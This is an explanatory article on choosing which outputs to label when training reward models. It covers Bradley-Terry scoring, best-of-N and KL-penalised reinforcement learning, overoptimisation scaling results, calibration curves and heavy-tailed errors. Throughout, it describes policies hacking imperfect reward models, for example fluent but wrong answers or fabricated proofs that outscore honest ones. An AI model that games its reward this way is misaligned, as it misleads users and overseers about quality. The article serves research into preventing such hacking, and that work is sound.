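# Which outputs to label when training a reward model: quality level, preference labels and reward hacking

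## Preference labels, reward models and overoptimisation

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a language model's output a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train assistants on tasks that no simple rule can grade. A unit test can check a program and an answer key can check a sum, but no comparable check exists for tone, helpfulness or good storytelling. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) lists the lack of a reward signal for such tasks among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning more widely on language tasks.

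The usual remedy is to learn the score from preference labels. A person or an AI judge reads two outputs to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model is trained on many thousands of these judgements, and a language model, called the policy, is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. When people supply the labels, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

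The reward model's score is only a proxy for quality. The model has been trained on a limited number of labels and makes mistakes, and a policy trained to raise its score will drift towards outputs that the model overrates. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is the most easily measured form of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. Labels cost money, so anyone who wants to prevent overoptimisation has to choose which outputs to label, whether poor, middling or excellent.

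### From labels to scores

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical process for collecting preference labels at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. Each conversation produced about four comparisons. The labels were noisy, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

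To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference matters. Adding ten to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score means nothing on its own.

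The reward model itself is normally a pretrained language model with a new final layer that emits a single number. For each labelled pair it scores both outputs, and training lowers the loss

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

averaged over all pairs. A model that puts the preferred output two points ahead incurs a loss of 0.13 on that pair; one that puts it two points behind incurs 2.13. The loss contains no term for outputs that resemble nothing in the labelled pairs. What the reward model assigns to those is extrapolation.

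### Two ways to optimise against the score

Best-of-N sampling is the simpler method. The policy generates N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change.

Reinforcement learning changes the parameters. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next batch comes from the altered policy, and the cycle repeats. To keep the policy from wandering too far, developers usually subtract a penalty and maximise

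average proxy score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy under optimisation, π₀ is the reference policy (the same model before optimisation), and β sets the price of moving away from it. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a given prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

summed over all possible outputs y. In words: take the outputs of the optimised policy, ask how many times more probable each has become, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The penalty can be very light. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 in runs whose divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, which takes less than a tenth of a point off the score, and they suspected they could have dropped it.

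For best-of-N, the conventional formula is KL = log N − (N − 1)/N, so 1,000 samples correspond to about 6 nats and 60,000 to about 10. The divergence grows slowly because best-of-N can only pick from outputs sampled from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, so it can make an output common even if it was too rare to appear in any practical number of samples.

### The gold-and-proxy experiment

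Tracking true quality throughout this process would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its judgements as the truth. They used it to label the better output in each of 100,000 pairs generated by the policy, without adding noise. They held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy, using best-of-N and PPO (in most runs without a KL penalty), and scored the outputs with the gold model.

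One riddle from their appendix, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates overoptimisation on a single prompt. Among 10 samples, the proxy ranked "A sponge" first, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 100 samples, the proxy ranked a muddled answer about a tornado first. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34, below the reference policy's average of zero. At 30,000 samples, an answer about a pothole ranked first and the gold score recovered to 0.55, which shows how erratic results on single prompts are.

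Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R, relative to the reference policy, with one curve for each method:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and between proxies (this β is unrelated to the penalty weight above). Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the exploited errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β with a gain of α²/4β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and bends down more gently. The team chose the parabola using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run up to N = 60,000. That is better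 support for the parabola than a good fit to data already collected.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same improvement, so KL divergence is not a comparable measure of optimisation across the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. It had an effect like early stopping, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

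Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. With 90,000 training labels, β in the reinforcement learning curve shrank steadily as the proxy reward model grew, while α hardly changed. More labels also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 labels did not improve the gold score, but training on 8,000 different labels improved it substantially, so the limit was the information in the labels rather than the amount of training.

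### Later confirmations and revisions

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the pattern with open models and added a condition in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the decline disappeared only when they used a KL penalty large enough to reduce performance considerably. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, extend the finding to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They call the eventual decline "a structural guarantee".

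Best-of-N selection with an imperfect proxy does not always reduce true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant, which gets every score wrong but still ranks all outputs correctly, so best-of-N can never do harm with it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved more generally that as N grows, expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on where in the score range the proxy is wrong. In one of their tests, the proxy matched true quality except in a top slice of its scores, where the researchers reversed the relationship, and true quality still rose and then collapsed.

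The effect of label count is clearer than it was in 2022. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 labels. The best true quality attainable grew like √(log M), where M is the number of labels. Going from 600 to 300,000 labels raises √(log M) by only 40%. For their smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M did not fit in any setting. In their theory, the KL divergence worth allowing also depends on the number of labels, increasing only with log M.

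That theory assumes that whoever chooses which pairs to label knows nothing about the quality of the outputs. The √(log M) law therefore describes labelling when pairs are chosen without that knowledge, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) suggests that a reward model's average accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to how well it withstands optimisation, though the results all rest on one learned gold judge. This casts doubt on weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that two reward models with equal loss on held-out labels would withstand optimisation equally well. The experiments used creative writing and reward models that give their verdicts in text. Models that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed test set, yet in seven of eight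 matched comparisons they produced policies with a lower peak gold rating. Within one training run, a checkpoint with 79.2% test accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Larger reward models kept helping even when they were bigger than the policy, and the weakest KL-type restraint tested gave the best result. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with reasoning and non-reasoning reward models, it split them 42 to 38.

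### Labels before optimisation, errors after it

Most labelled pairs come from the model before optimisation. Coste and colleagues drew two replies per instruction from their starting model, and Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 per prompt from a fixed reference policy. This is convenient because the starting model is already available when labelling begins. But the policy exploits the reward model's errors on outputs it writes later, during optimisation. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this mismatch in terms of quality: the initial model's outputs receive low rewards, so a reward model trained on them becomes miscalibrated at high rewards.

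Bai and colleagues saw this in their own systems. They split their labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the two. The models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for optimisation scored the policy higher than the other did. In a separate test, they kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and the reward model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores.

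How to allocate labels depends on how much each reason contributes. Extra labels on the highest-quality outputs directly reduce the scarcity of data, but they help less with the difficulty of comparing those outputs, which also makes the labels less reliable. Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a lack of data and collected fresh labels on the optimised policy's outputs. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that overoptimisation tends to decrease over repeated rounds of this process.

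Anthropic unintentionally tested the opposite allocation when it collected data on harmful requests. Workers chose the *more* harmful reply, which made the conversations progressively worse and left the dataset with almost no sophisticated answers to harmful requests. Early policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the lack of high-quality responses in the data, although they also noted that refusal is easy to learn and hard to improve on.

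### Three meanings of "top"

Advice to label "the top" is ambiguous, and its readings recommend different purchases.

- *High true quality* means the outputs a careful judge would rate best. An expert's answer belongs here even if the policy would never write it.
- *High proxy score* means the outputs the current reward model ranks best, deservedly or not. The tornado answer qualifies.
- *The frontier* is the region of outputs the policy will produce after optimisation, most of them rare before it.

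With a perfect reward model, the highest-scoring outputs would also be the best. Under best-of-N sampling, the highest-scoring outputs come from the reference policy, so a developer can sample them in advance. Under reinforcement learning, they may not appear in any sample of practical size from the reference policy, and they change whenever a retrained reward model changes what the policy writes.

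Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested their reward models on two replies, written by researchers, to a question about US presidential elections. One reply honestly admitted ignorance, and the other was fluent, detailed and subtly wrong. The reward models scored the wrong reply much higher, perhaps because they had been trained only on text from language models. Its proxy score was therefore high even though its true quality was low. This error does no damage until the policy starts to write that way, so whether the reply was worth labelling depends on how close the policy is to doing so.

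## How optimisation shifts weight to the top of the distribution

An error in a reward model matters only if it changes what the policy produces. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both put more weight on outputs with high proxy scores than on outputs with low ones. Simple formulas give the weight of each part of the score range.

### The weight of each quantile under best-of-N

Suppose we rank every output that the reference policy might write for a prompt by its proxy score. Let u be an output's quantile in that ranking, so that an output at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the others. Ignoring ties, a random sample is equally likely to fall at any quantile. One sample falls below u with probability u, and N independent samples all fall below it with probability u^N. The winner is the highest of the N, so this is also the probability that the winner falls below u. Differentiating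 gives the density of winners at each quantile:

N · u^(N−1)

The chance that the winner comes from the top 10% of scores is 1 − 0.9^N, and similar formulas hold for smaller slices.

| Samples N | Average quantile of winner | Winner in top 10% | Winner in top 1% | Winner in top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.941 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
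| 64 | 0.985 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | ~100% | ~100% | 63% |

The winner comes from the lower half of the range 6% of the time at N = 4 and about once in 65,000 times at N = 16. These figures depend only on the order of the scores.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact version of this distribution for a finite set of outputs. It also shows that the conventional formula for best-of-N's KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, is an upper bound, not an equality. The bound is close when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples, as with long free-form text, but it can be far too high for short answers. If a policy has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

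### The weight under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β has a known optimal policy:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the proxy score of output y. A one-point lead in score multiplies an output's relative probability by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the optimised policy's density at quantile u is proportional to exp(u/β), which closely resembles best-of-N. With β = 1/17, the policy draws 82% of its outputs from the top 10%, at an average quantile of 0.941 and a KL divergence of 1.83 nats. Best-of-16 has almost the same values. Khalaf and colleagues found an even closer match to the exponential formula by drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. For evenly spread scores, this variant's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the formula's at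 the same average proxy score.

The two methods can differ when the scores have another shape, because the exponential formula depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that the match is exact only when the proxy score is a constant plus β(N − 1) · log u, which makes exp(r/β) proportional to u^(N−1). For a bell-shaped score distribution, at the KL divergence of best-of-16, the exponential formula draws about 34% of outputs from the top 1% of scores, compared with 15% for best-of-16.

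The formula describes the result of training to completion. At the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a one-point lead in reward would multiply an output's relative probability by exp(1,000). Their runs stopped far short of that, so the length of training probably limited the shift more than β did.

A policy's KL divergence from the reference policy limits how far up the ranking of outputs it can move. To produce only outputs from the top fraction p of the reference policy's distribution, a policy needs a divergence of at least log(1/p). That is 2.3 nats for the top 10%, 4.6 for the top 1% and 13.8 for the top millionth. At 50 nats, a policy could in principle write only outputs that the reference policy produces about twice in 10²² attempts. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence inefficiently, so real runs move less far.

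A developer can also build a preference for high-scoring outputs into the training objective. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that follows a weighted sum of the best-of-k gradients for every k, with weight 1/k. This gives rare high-scoring outputs more influence than they have in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A proxy that puts outputs in the wrong order

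Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, used the exponential weights to compare errors in different parts of the range. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The true quality of the reference policy's outputs is uniform between 0 and 1. This costs little generality, since true quality can stand for an output's rank. Average quality then equals the win rate against the reference policy.
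- The proxy score is a fixed function f of true quality, so two equally good outputs always get the same score.
- The proxy scores are also uniform between 0 and 1. The proxy therefore only rearranges the outputs, giving each one a score that would be correct for another.

Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends on β and not on f, because rearranging the outputs leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. Every possible proxy can therefore be compared at the same KL divergence. The optimised policy's average true quality is

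∫ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the output with proxy score u. An error at score u counts in proportion to exp(u/β), so with β = 0.1 an error at the very top counts about 22,000 times as much as one of the same size at the very bottom.

Zhang and colleagues calculated win rates for four patterns, writing q for true quality:

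- *Correct:* f(q) = q.
- *Reversed:* f(q) = 1 − q.
- *Top c wrong:* the best fraction c of outputs is in reverse order, with f(q) = 2 − c − q for q above 1 − c, and the rest are correct.
- *Worst c wrong:* the worst fraction c is in reverse order, with f(q) = c − q for q up to c, and the rest are correct.

When the proxy was wrong about the top outputs, the win rate looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but fell as the divergence grew. When the proxy was correct only for the top 10%, the win rate approached the best achievable at moderate divergence, even though the proxy misjudged everything else. With the top 40% correct, the win rate was close to the best achievable at every divergence tested. They concluded that overoptimisation comes mainly from inaccuracy among high-reward outputs and that ranking those outputs correctly is enough, so they built grading rubrics from excellent responses.

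The same patterns can be calculated for best-of-N by replacing exp(u/β) with N·u^(N−1). The table shows the winner's average true quality, compared with an average of 0.5 for a random output.

| Error pattern | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 1 |
| Worst 10% reversed | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 1 |
| Top 10% reversed | 0.798 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.9 |
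| Top 50% reversed | 0.656 | 0.559 | 0.515 | 0.5 |
| Worst 90% reversed | 0.446 | 0.794 | 0.984 | 1 |
| All reversed | 0.200 | 0.059 | 0.015 | 0 |

Take the top 10% reversed at N = 16. An output with proxy score u above 0.9 has true quality 1.9 − u instead of u, a loss of 2u − 1.9. This is negative for scores between 0.90 and 0.95, where the outputs are better than they look, and positive above 0.95. Weighting by the density of winners gives

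∫ (2u − 1.9) · 16u¹⁵ du ≈ 0.0205

with the integral running from 0.9 to 1. The winner's average quality falls by about two percentile points, from 0.941 to 0.921, although 81% of winners come from the affected region. Reversing the worst 10% costs about 10⁻¹⁷.

The loss from the top reversal is small because every output in the top 10% has a true quality of at least 0.9, whatever order the proxy puts them in. Reordering outputs within the best fraction c never lowers true quality by more than c. With the top 10% reversed, quality still follows the usual pattern of overoptimisation, rising to 0.926 at N = 25 and then declining, but it never falls below 0.9 again. With the top 50% reversed, it peaks at 0.656 and falls back to 0.5, the reference policy's average.

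This narrows the conclusion that Zhang and colleagues drew. Confusing excellent outputs with very good ones loses some of the benefit of optimisation, but it cannot make true quality collapse. A collapse requires the proxy to be wrong about a large share of outputs or to give top scores to bad ones. A top-c reversal with a small c cannot represent bad outputs at the top, because it only reorders good outputs.

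The encouraging result for a correct top 10% has a similar limitation. It depends on the proxy both ranking the best outputs correctly and giving none of the other 90% a high score. A reward model needs to do both, but training it on comparisons between excellent outputs may teach it only the ranking.

### The calibration curve

Real reward models give equally good outputs different scores, so no function f maps true quality to the proxy score. The calibration curve Q(u), which is the average true quality of outputs at quantile u of the proxy score, is a more general description because it makes no assumption about how the errors arose. Q(u) rises all the way for a perfect ranking, but bends down at the end if bad outputs reach the top scores.

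The average true quality V(N) of the best-of-N winner is the average of this curve, weighted by the density of winners:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this identity, which Khalaf and colleagues used earlier. The identity follows from the derivation above because the winner's quantile u has density N·u^(N−1) and outputs at that quantile have average quality Q(u). One set of outputs with proxy scores and quality labels is therefore enough to estimate V(N) for every N up to the size of the set. As N grows, V(N) approaches the value of Q at the top quantile, which depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed.

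Gui and colleagues also derived what one more sample is worth:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the change in the calibration curve at u. To see why, imagine adding a sample to the N already drawn. It changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and the result then changes by the difference in Q between the two quantiles. A given level u lies between them if the current winner is below it, which has probability u^N, and the new sample is above it, which has probability 1 − u. The product of these probabilities is the weight in the formula.

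This weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1). The value of drawing one more sample therefore depends mostly on the slope of Q near the 90th percentile when N = 9, and near the 99th when N = 99. Another sample helps on average if Q rises there, and usually does harm if Q falls.

Gui and colleagues proved that V(N) has no more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, drawing more samples never lowers average true quality. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) can turn down at most once, so a developer can stop at the first N where another sample doesn't increase V(N).

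The result also shows that a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues is missing a condition. They state that true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, for any bounded, non-negative measure of true quality, but this can fail when Q itself changes direction more than once. Suppose outputs have quality 0 up to the 30th percentile of proxy scores, 1 from the 30th to the 80th, 0 from the 80th to the 99.9th and 1 above that. Average quality rises from 0.50 at N = 1 to 0.55 at N = 2, drops to 0.03 around N = 24 and recovers to 0.63 by N = 1,000. Averaging over easy and hard prompts can also produce a curve that changes direction several times, even if the curve for each prompt does so only once.

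An experiment on mathematics problems shows how the two curves are connected. Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each of 500 problems, then scored those answers with the Tulu-3 8B reward model. When the reward model received both the question and the answer, the answers it scored in the top 1% were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average, and the researchers found no statistically supported decline in best-of-N accuracy up to N = 256. When it received only the answer, its top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, and best-of-N accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell 6.0 points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

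The change of format, rather than the missing question, may have caused the decline, because the researchers did not find good evidence of a decline when they replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the usual chat format. This uncertainty about why the reward model went wrong does not affect the link between the calibration curve and the decline.

### Defects that stay hidden at small N

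Because small values of N rarely select from the extreme top, a reward model can have a serious defect there without any visible effect. Suppose that two reward models have the same calibration curve except in the top fraction δ of scores. Gui and colleagues proved that their best-of-N results can differ by at most

(highest quality − lowest quality) · (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

The second factor, the probability that the winner comes from the top δ, is at most Nδ. A defect in this region therefore has little effect while N is much smaller than 1/δ, and nearly its full effect once N is much larger than that. Gui and colleagues call such regions "invisible tails". As a rule of thumb, the result at a given N depends on the top 1/N of scores.

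If quality is measured from 0 to 1, a defect in the top 0.1% of the distribution can change the average best-of-N result by at most 0.016 at N = 16, 0.10 at N = 100 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. A developer who tests the system at N = 16 would probably miss a defect that a user who later draws 1,000 samples would encounter. When Khalaf and colleagues confined the reversal in their proxy to the top 5% of 60,000 responses, a softer selection rule, tuned with access to true quality, achieved around 10% more true quality than best-of-N from about N = 50.

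Tests up to a limited N therefore cannot rule out a later decline. If results rise up to N = 256, for example, that is evidence only about N up to 256. For any calibration curve and any largest tested N, Gui and colleagues constructed a second curve whose results are almost indistinguishable up to that N but eventually return to the average quality of a random output.

Reinforcement learning has a counterpart to this result. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compared a policy trained on a proxy reward with one trained on true quality, where the two rewards differ only on outputs that are improbable at the start. They proved that the two policies stay close for a limited training time. For the guarantee to cover longer training, those outputs must start out exponentially less probable. The result explains why rare errors do little damage early in training,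 but it guarantees almost nothing about a long run.

Shang and colleagues also found that errors on outputs scored below the starting policy's average are usually harmless, since training tends to make those outputs rarer anyway. The exception is an excellent output that the reward model scores too low, because the policy may then never learn to produce it.

Mediocre outputs can still matter during training. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, update the policy in proportion to how often each output appears, so a common, mediocre output can gain probability at the expense of a rare, excellent one. Shang and colleagues proved that this can stall progress for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring a mediocre output too low can then speed up improvement, and scoring a poor output as mediocre can slow it down. The exponential formula doesn't capture these effects because it describes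 only the end of training. The proofs use a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, so they don't establish how often these effects occur.

### Weak and strong optimisation

Under very weak optimisation, the top has no special importance. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, studied the exponential formula at small KL divergences. If d is the square root of the divergence, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues, the gain in true quality is approximately

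A·d + B·d²

This has the same shape as the parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, although Choi and colleagues derived it only for the start of the curve. The constant A equals √2 times the covariance between true quality and proxy score, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy score. The covariance is calculated over all of the reference policy's outputs, good or bad. B corrects for how quality changes as weight begins to move towards high scores.

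Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, then used A and B to predict the gain on other items from the same collections. The predictions were more accurate with B included than with A alone. In a small test with DPO training, the gain was about half what the exponential formula gives at the same divergence. They checked the predictions only up to a divergence of 0.1 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats that the conventional formula gives for best-of-2.

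The error patterns from the earlier table show how quickly this balance changes. At N = 2, the density of winners is linear (2u), and reversing the worst 10% of outputs lowers the winner's expected quality by exactly as much as reversing the top 10%, about 0.0003. At N = 4, the drop from reversing the top 10% is 300 times as large as the drop from reversing the worst 10%, and at N = 16 it is around 10¹⁵ times as large.

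The effect of errors across the middle and bottom of the distribution fades more slowly as N grows. If the proxy ranks the top 10% correctly and reverses everything else, best-of-4 does worse than choosing at random, with an average quality of 0.446. At N = 64, the same proxy achieves an average quality within 0.001 of a perfect proxy's.

The score range that needs accurate labels therefore depends on how hard the developer intends to optimise. The middle 80% of best-of-4 winners fall between the 56th and 97th percentiles of proxy scores. The range is the 87th to the 99.3rd percentile for best-of-16, and the 96.5th to the 99.8th for best-of-64. A long reinforcement learning run can move beyond all of these ranges. Because these are percentiles of the proxy score, the ranges include any bad outputs that the reward model wrongly scores as excellent.

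## Bad outputs that the reward model ranks at the top

A typical reward hack is a poor output with an excellent score, such as a confident answer full of invented facts. Wang and colleagues attribute such hacks to compression. A reward model reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and other qualities to a single number, so very different outputs can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may score equally well, and the fabricated one is often easier to produce.

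Real reward models give most poor outputs low scores and overrate a few. The fixed-function model of Zhang and colleagues doesn't capture this, because it implies that if one poor output got a top score, every equally poor output would too.

### A rare output with the highest score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which the reference policy can write only three outputs for one prompt. The proxy score is 0.6 times true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that the preference labels happened to reward but that has no value to users.

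| Output | Probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

An ordinary poor answer with the same true quality as the hack (0.4) but a spurious feature of only 0.2 would score 0.32. Since the two answers have the same true quality but different scores, the score can't be a function of true quality alone.

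This reward model looks good on random outputs. Its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality, and it ranks 92% of random pairs of different outputs correctly. Its one serious error is on an output that makes up 2% of the total.

Under best-of-N, the hack wins whenever it appears among the N samples, which has probability 1 − 0.98^N. The mediocre answer wins only if all N samples are mediocre, which has probability 0.49^N. The good answer wins otherwise. The winner's expected true quality is therefore

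V(N) = 0.9 · (0.98^N − 0.49^N) + 0.6 · 0.49^N + 0.4 · (1 − 0.98^N)

| Samples N | Good answer wins | Mediocre answer wins | Hack wins | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.844 |
| 16 | 72% | ~0% | 28% | 0.762 |
| 64 | 27% | ~0% | 73% | 0.537 |
| 256 | 1% | ~0% | 99% | 0.403 |

Average true quality peaks at N = 4, and from N = 19 onwards best-of-N does worse than picking an output at random. At N = 4 the hack is already almost four times as common among the selected outputs as at N = 1, but average quality still rises up to that point because good answers are also replacing mediocre ones.

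Under a KL penalty, the size of the hack's score matters as well as its rank. With β = 1, the exponential formula raises the hack's probability only from 2% to 2.2%. If the reward model scored the hack at 10 instead of 0.64, that probability would be 99.6%. Best-of-N would give identical results in both cases. Gans points out that as β approaches zero, the policy produces only the hack and true quality falls to 0.4.

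### Labelling by true quality or by proxy score

If a developer in this example takes "label the top" to mean "label the best outputs", they will compare good answers with each other or with mediocre ones. None of these comparisons includes the hack, so its score will fall only if the reward model happens to generalise from the labels on other outputs.

The hack accounts for the entire top 2% of proxy scores, so selecting outputs by proxy score finds it immediately. About 39 of 1,000 random pairs compare the hack with a different output. If the developer instead pairs the winner of a best-of-64 selection with a random output, about 717 of 1,000 pairs do. A careful judge will prefer the other output each time, and training on those labels lowers the hack's score.

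The weights in the previous section depend on an output's position in the proxy ranking, so they are a reason to label high-scoring outputs, whatever their true quality. They favour labelling truly excellent outputs only to the extent that those outputs also score highly.

Labeling only the outputs with the highest proxy scores misses excellent outputs that the reward model underrates. Shang and colleagues showed that such errors can stop a policy from ever learning to produce those outputs. Correcting the errors requires excellent examples from somewhere other than the top of the proxy ranking.

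### When a higher score stops indicating higher quality

How many bad outputs reach the top depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. A simple model is

proxy score = true quality + error

where the error is independent of true quality, and true quality has a fixed upper and lower limit. A very high score then has two possible explanations, high quality or a large error.

Suppose that half of all outputs are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. A good output needs an error of r − 1 to reach the score r, and a bad output needs an error of r. If p is the probability density of the error, the odds that an output with score r is good are

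p(r − 1) / p(r)

These odds depend on how much rarer errors become with each additional point of size. The table shows the resulting share of good outputs at four scores. The Laplace distribution's tail shrinks exponentially. Student's t distribution has a heavy tail, meaning it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

| Error distribution | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 8 | Score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
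| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 97% | 99.9% | ~100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 62% | 55% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad | 67% | 14% | ~0% | ~0% |

Gui and colleagues proved the general result behind the first three rows, for any bounded measure of quality:

- *Gaussian errors.* Best-of-N keeps improving towards the highest possible quality, but very slowly. When quality varies continuously, the remaining shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(log N).
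- *Laplace errors.* Quality rises to a plateau above the average but below the maximum. More samples then have almost no effect.
- *Heavy-tailed errors.* Quality eventually returns to the average of a random output. If any number of samples beats a random choice, some finite number is best.

When the errors have heavy tails, the best N can be small. Gui and colleagues calculated that the best N is 11 when half of all outputs are good and the errors follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Tripling the size of the errors did not change this. With 5 degrees of freedom, which gives a lighter tail, the best N was between 22 and 24.

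Even if only a small share of the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, selecting more strongly for reward eventually brings quality back to the average for randomly chosen outputs. A smaller share only delays this. In the long run, these errors can't push quality below that average, because they are no more common among bad outputs than among good ones.

### Larger errors on bad outputs

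The last row of the table drops that condition. The errors average zero for both groups but are twice as large for bad outputs. The reward model still ranks a good output above a bad one 67% of the time. But about 94% of the outputs that score above 4, the top 1.2%, are bad.

This happens because a Gaussian density falls in proportion to exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the score and σ is the standard deviation. A larger σ changes a term in the exponent that grows with r², while higher quality changes only a term that grows with r. At a high enough score, any difference in σ, however small, therefore outweighs the difference in quality.

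Gui and colleagues proved that when a reward model's errors are Gaussian and their size depends on output quality, best-of-N converges to whichever quality level has the largest errors. Large errors are therefore dangerous mainly when they are concentrated on bad outputs. Selection converges to the worst possible result if the worst outputs have the largest errors, but to the best if the best outputs do.

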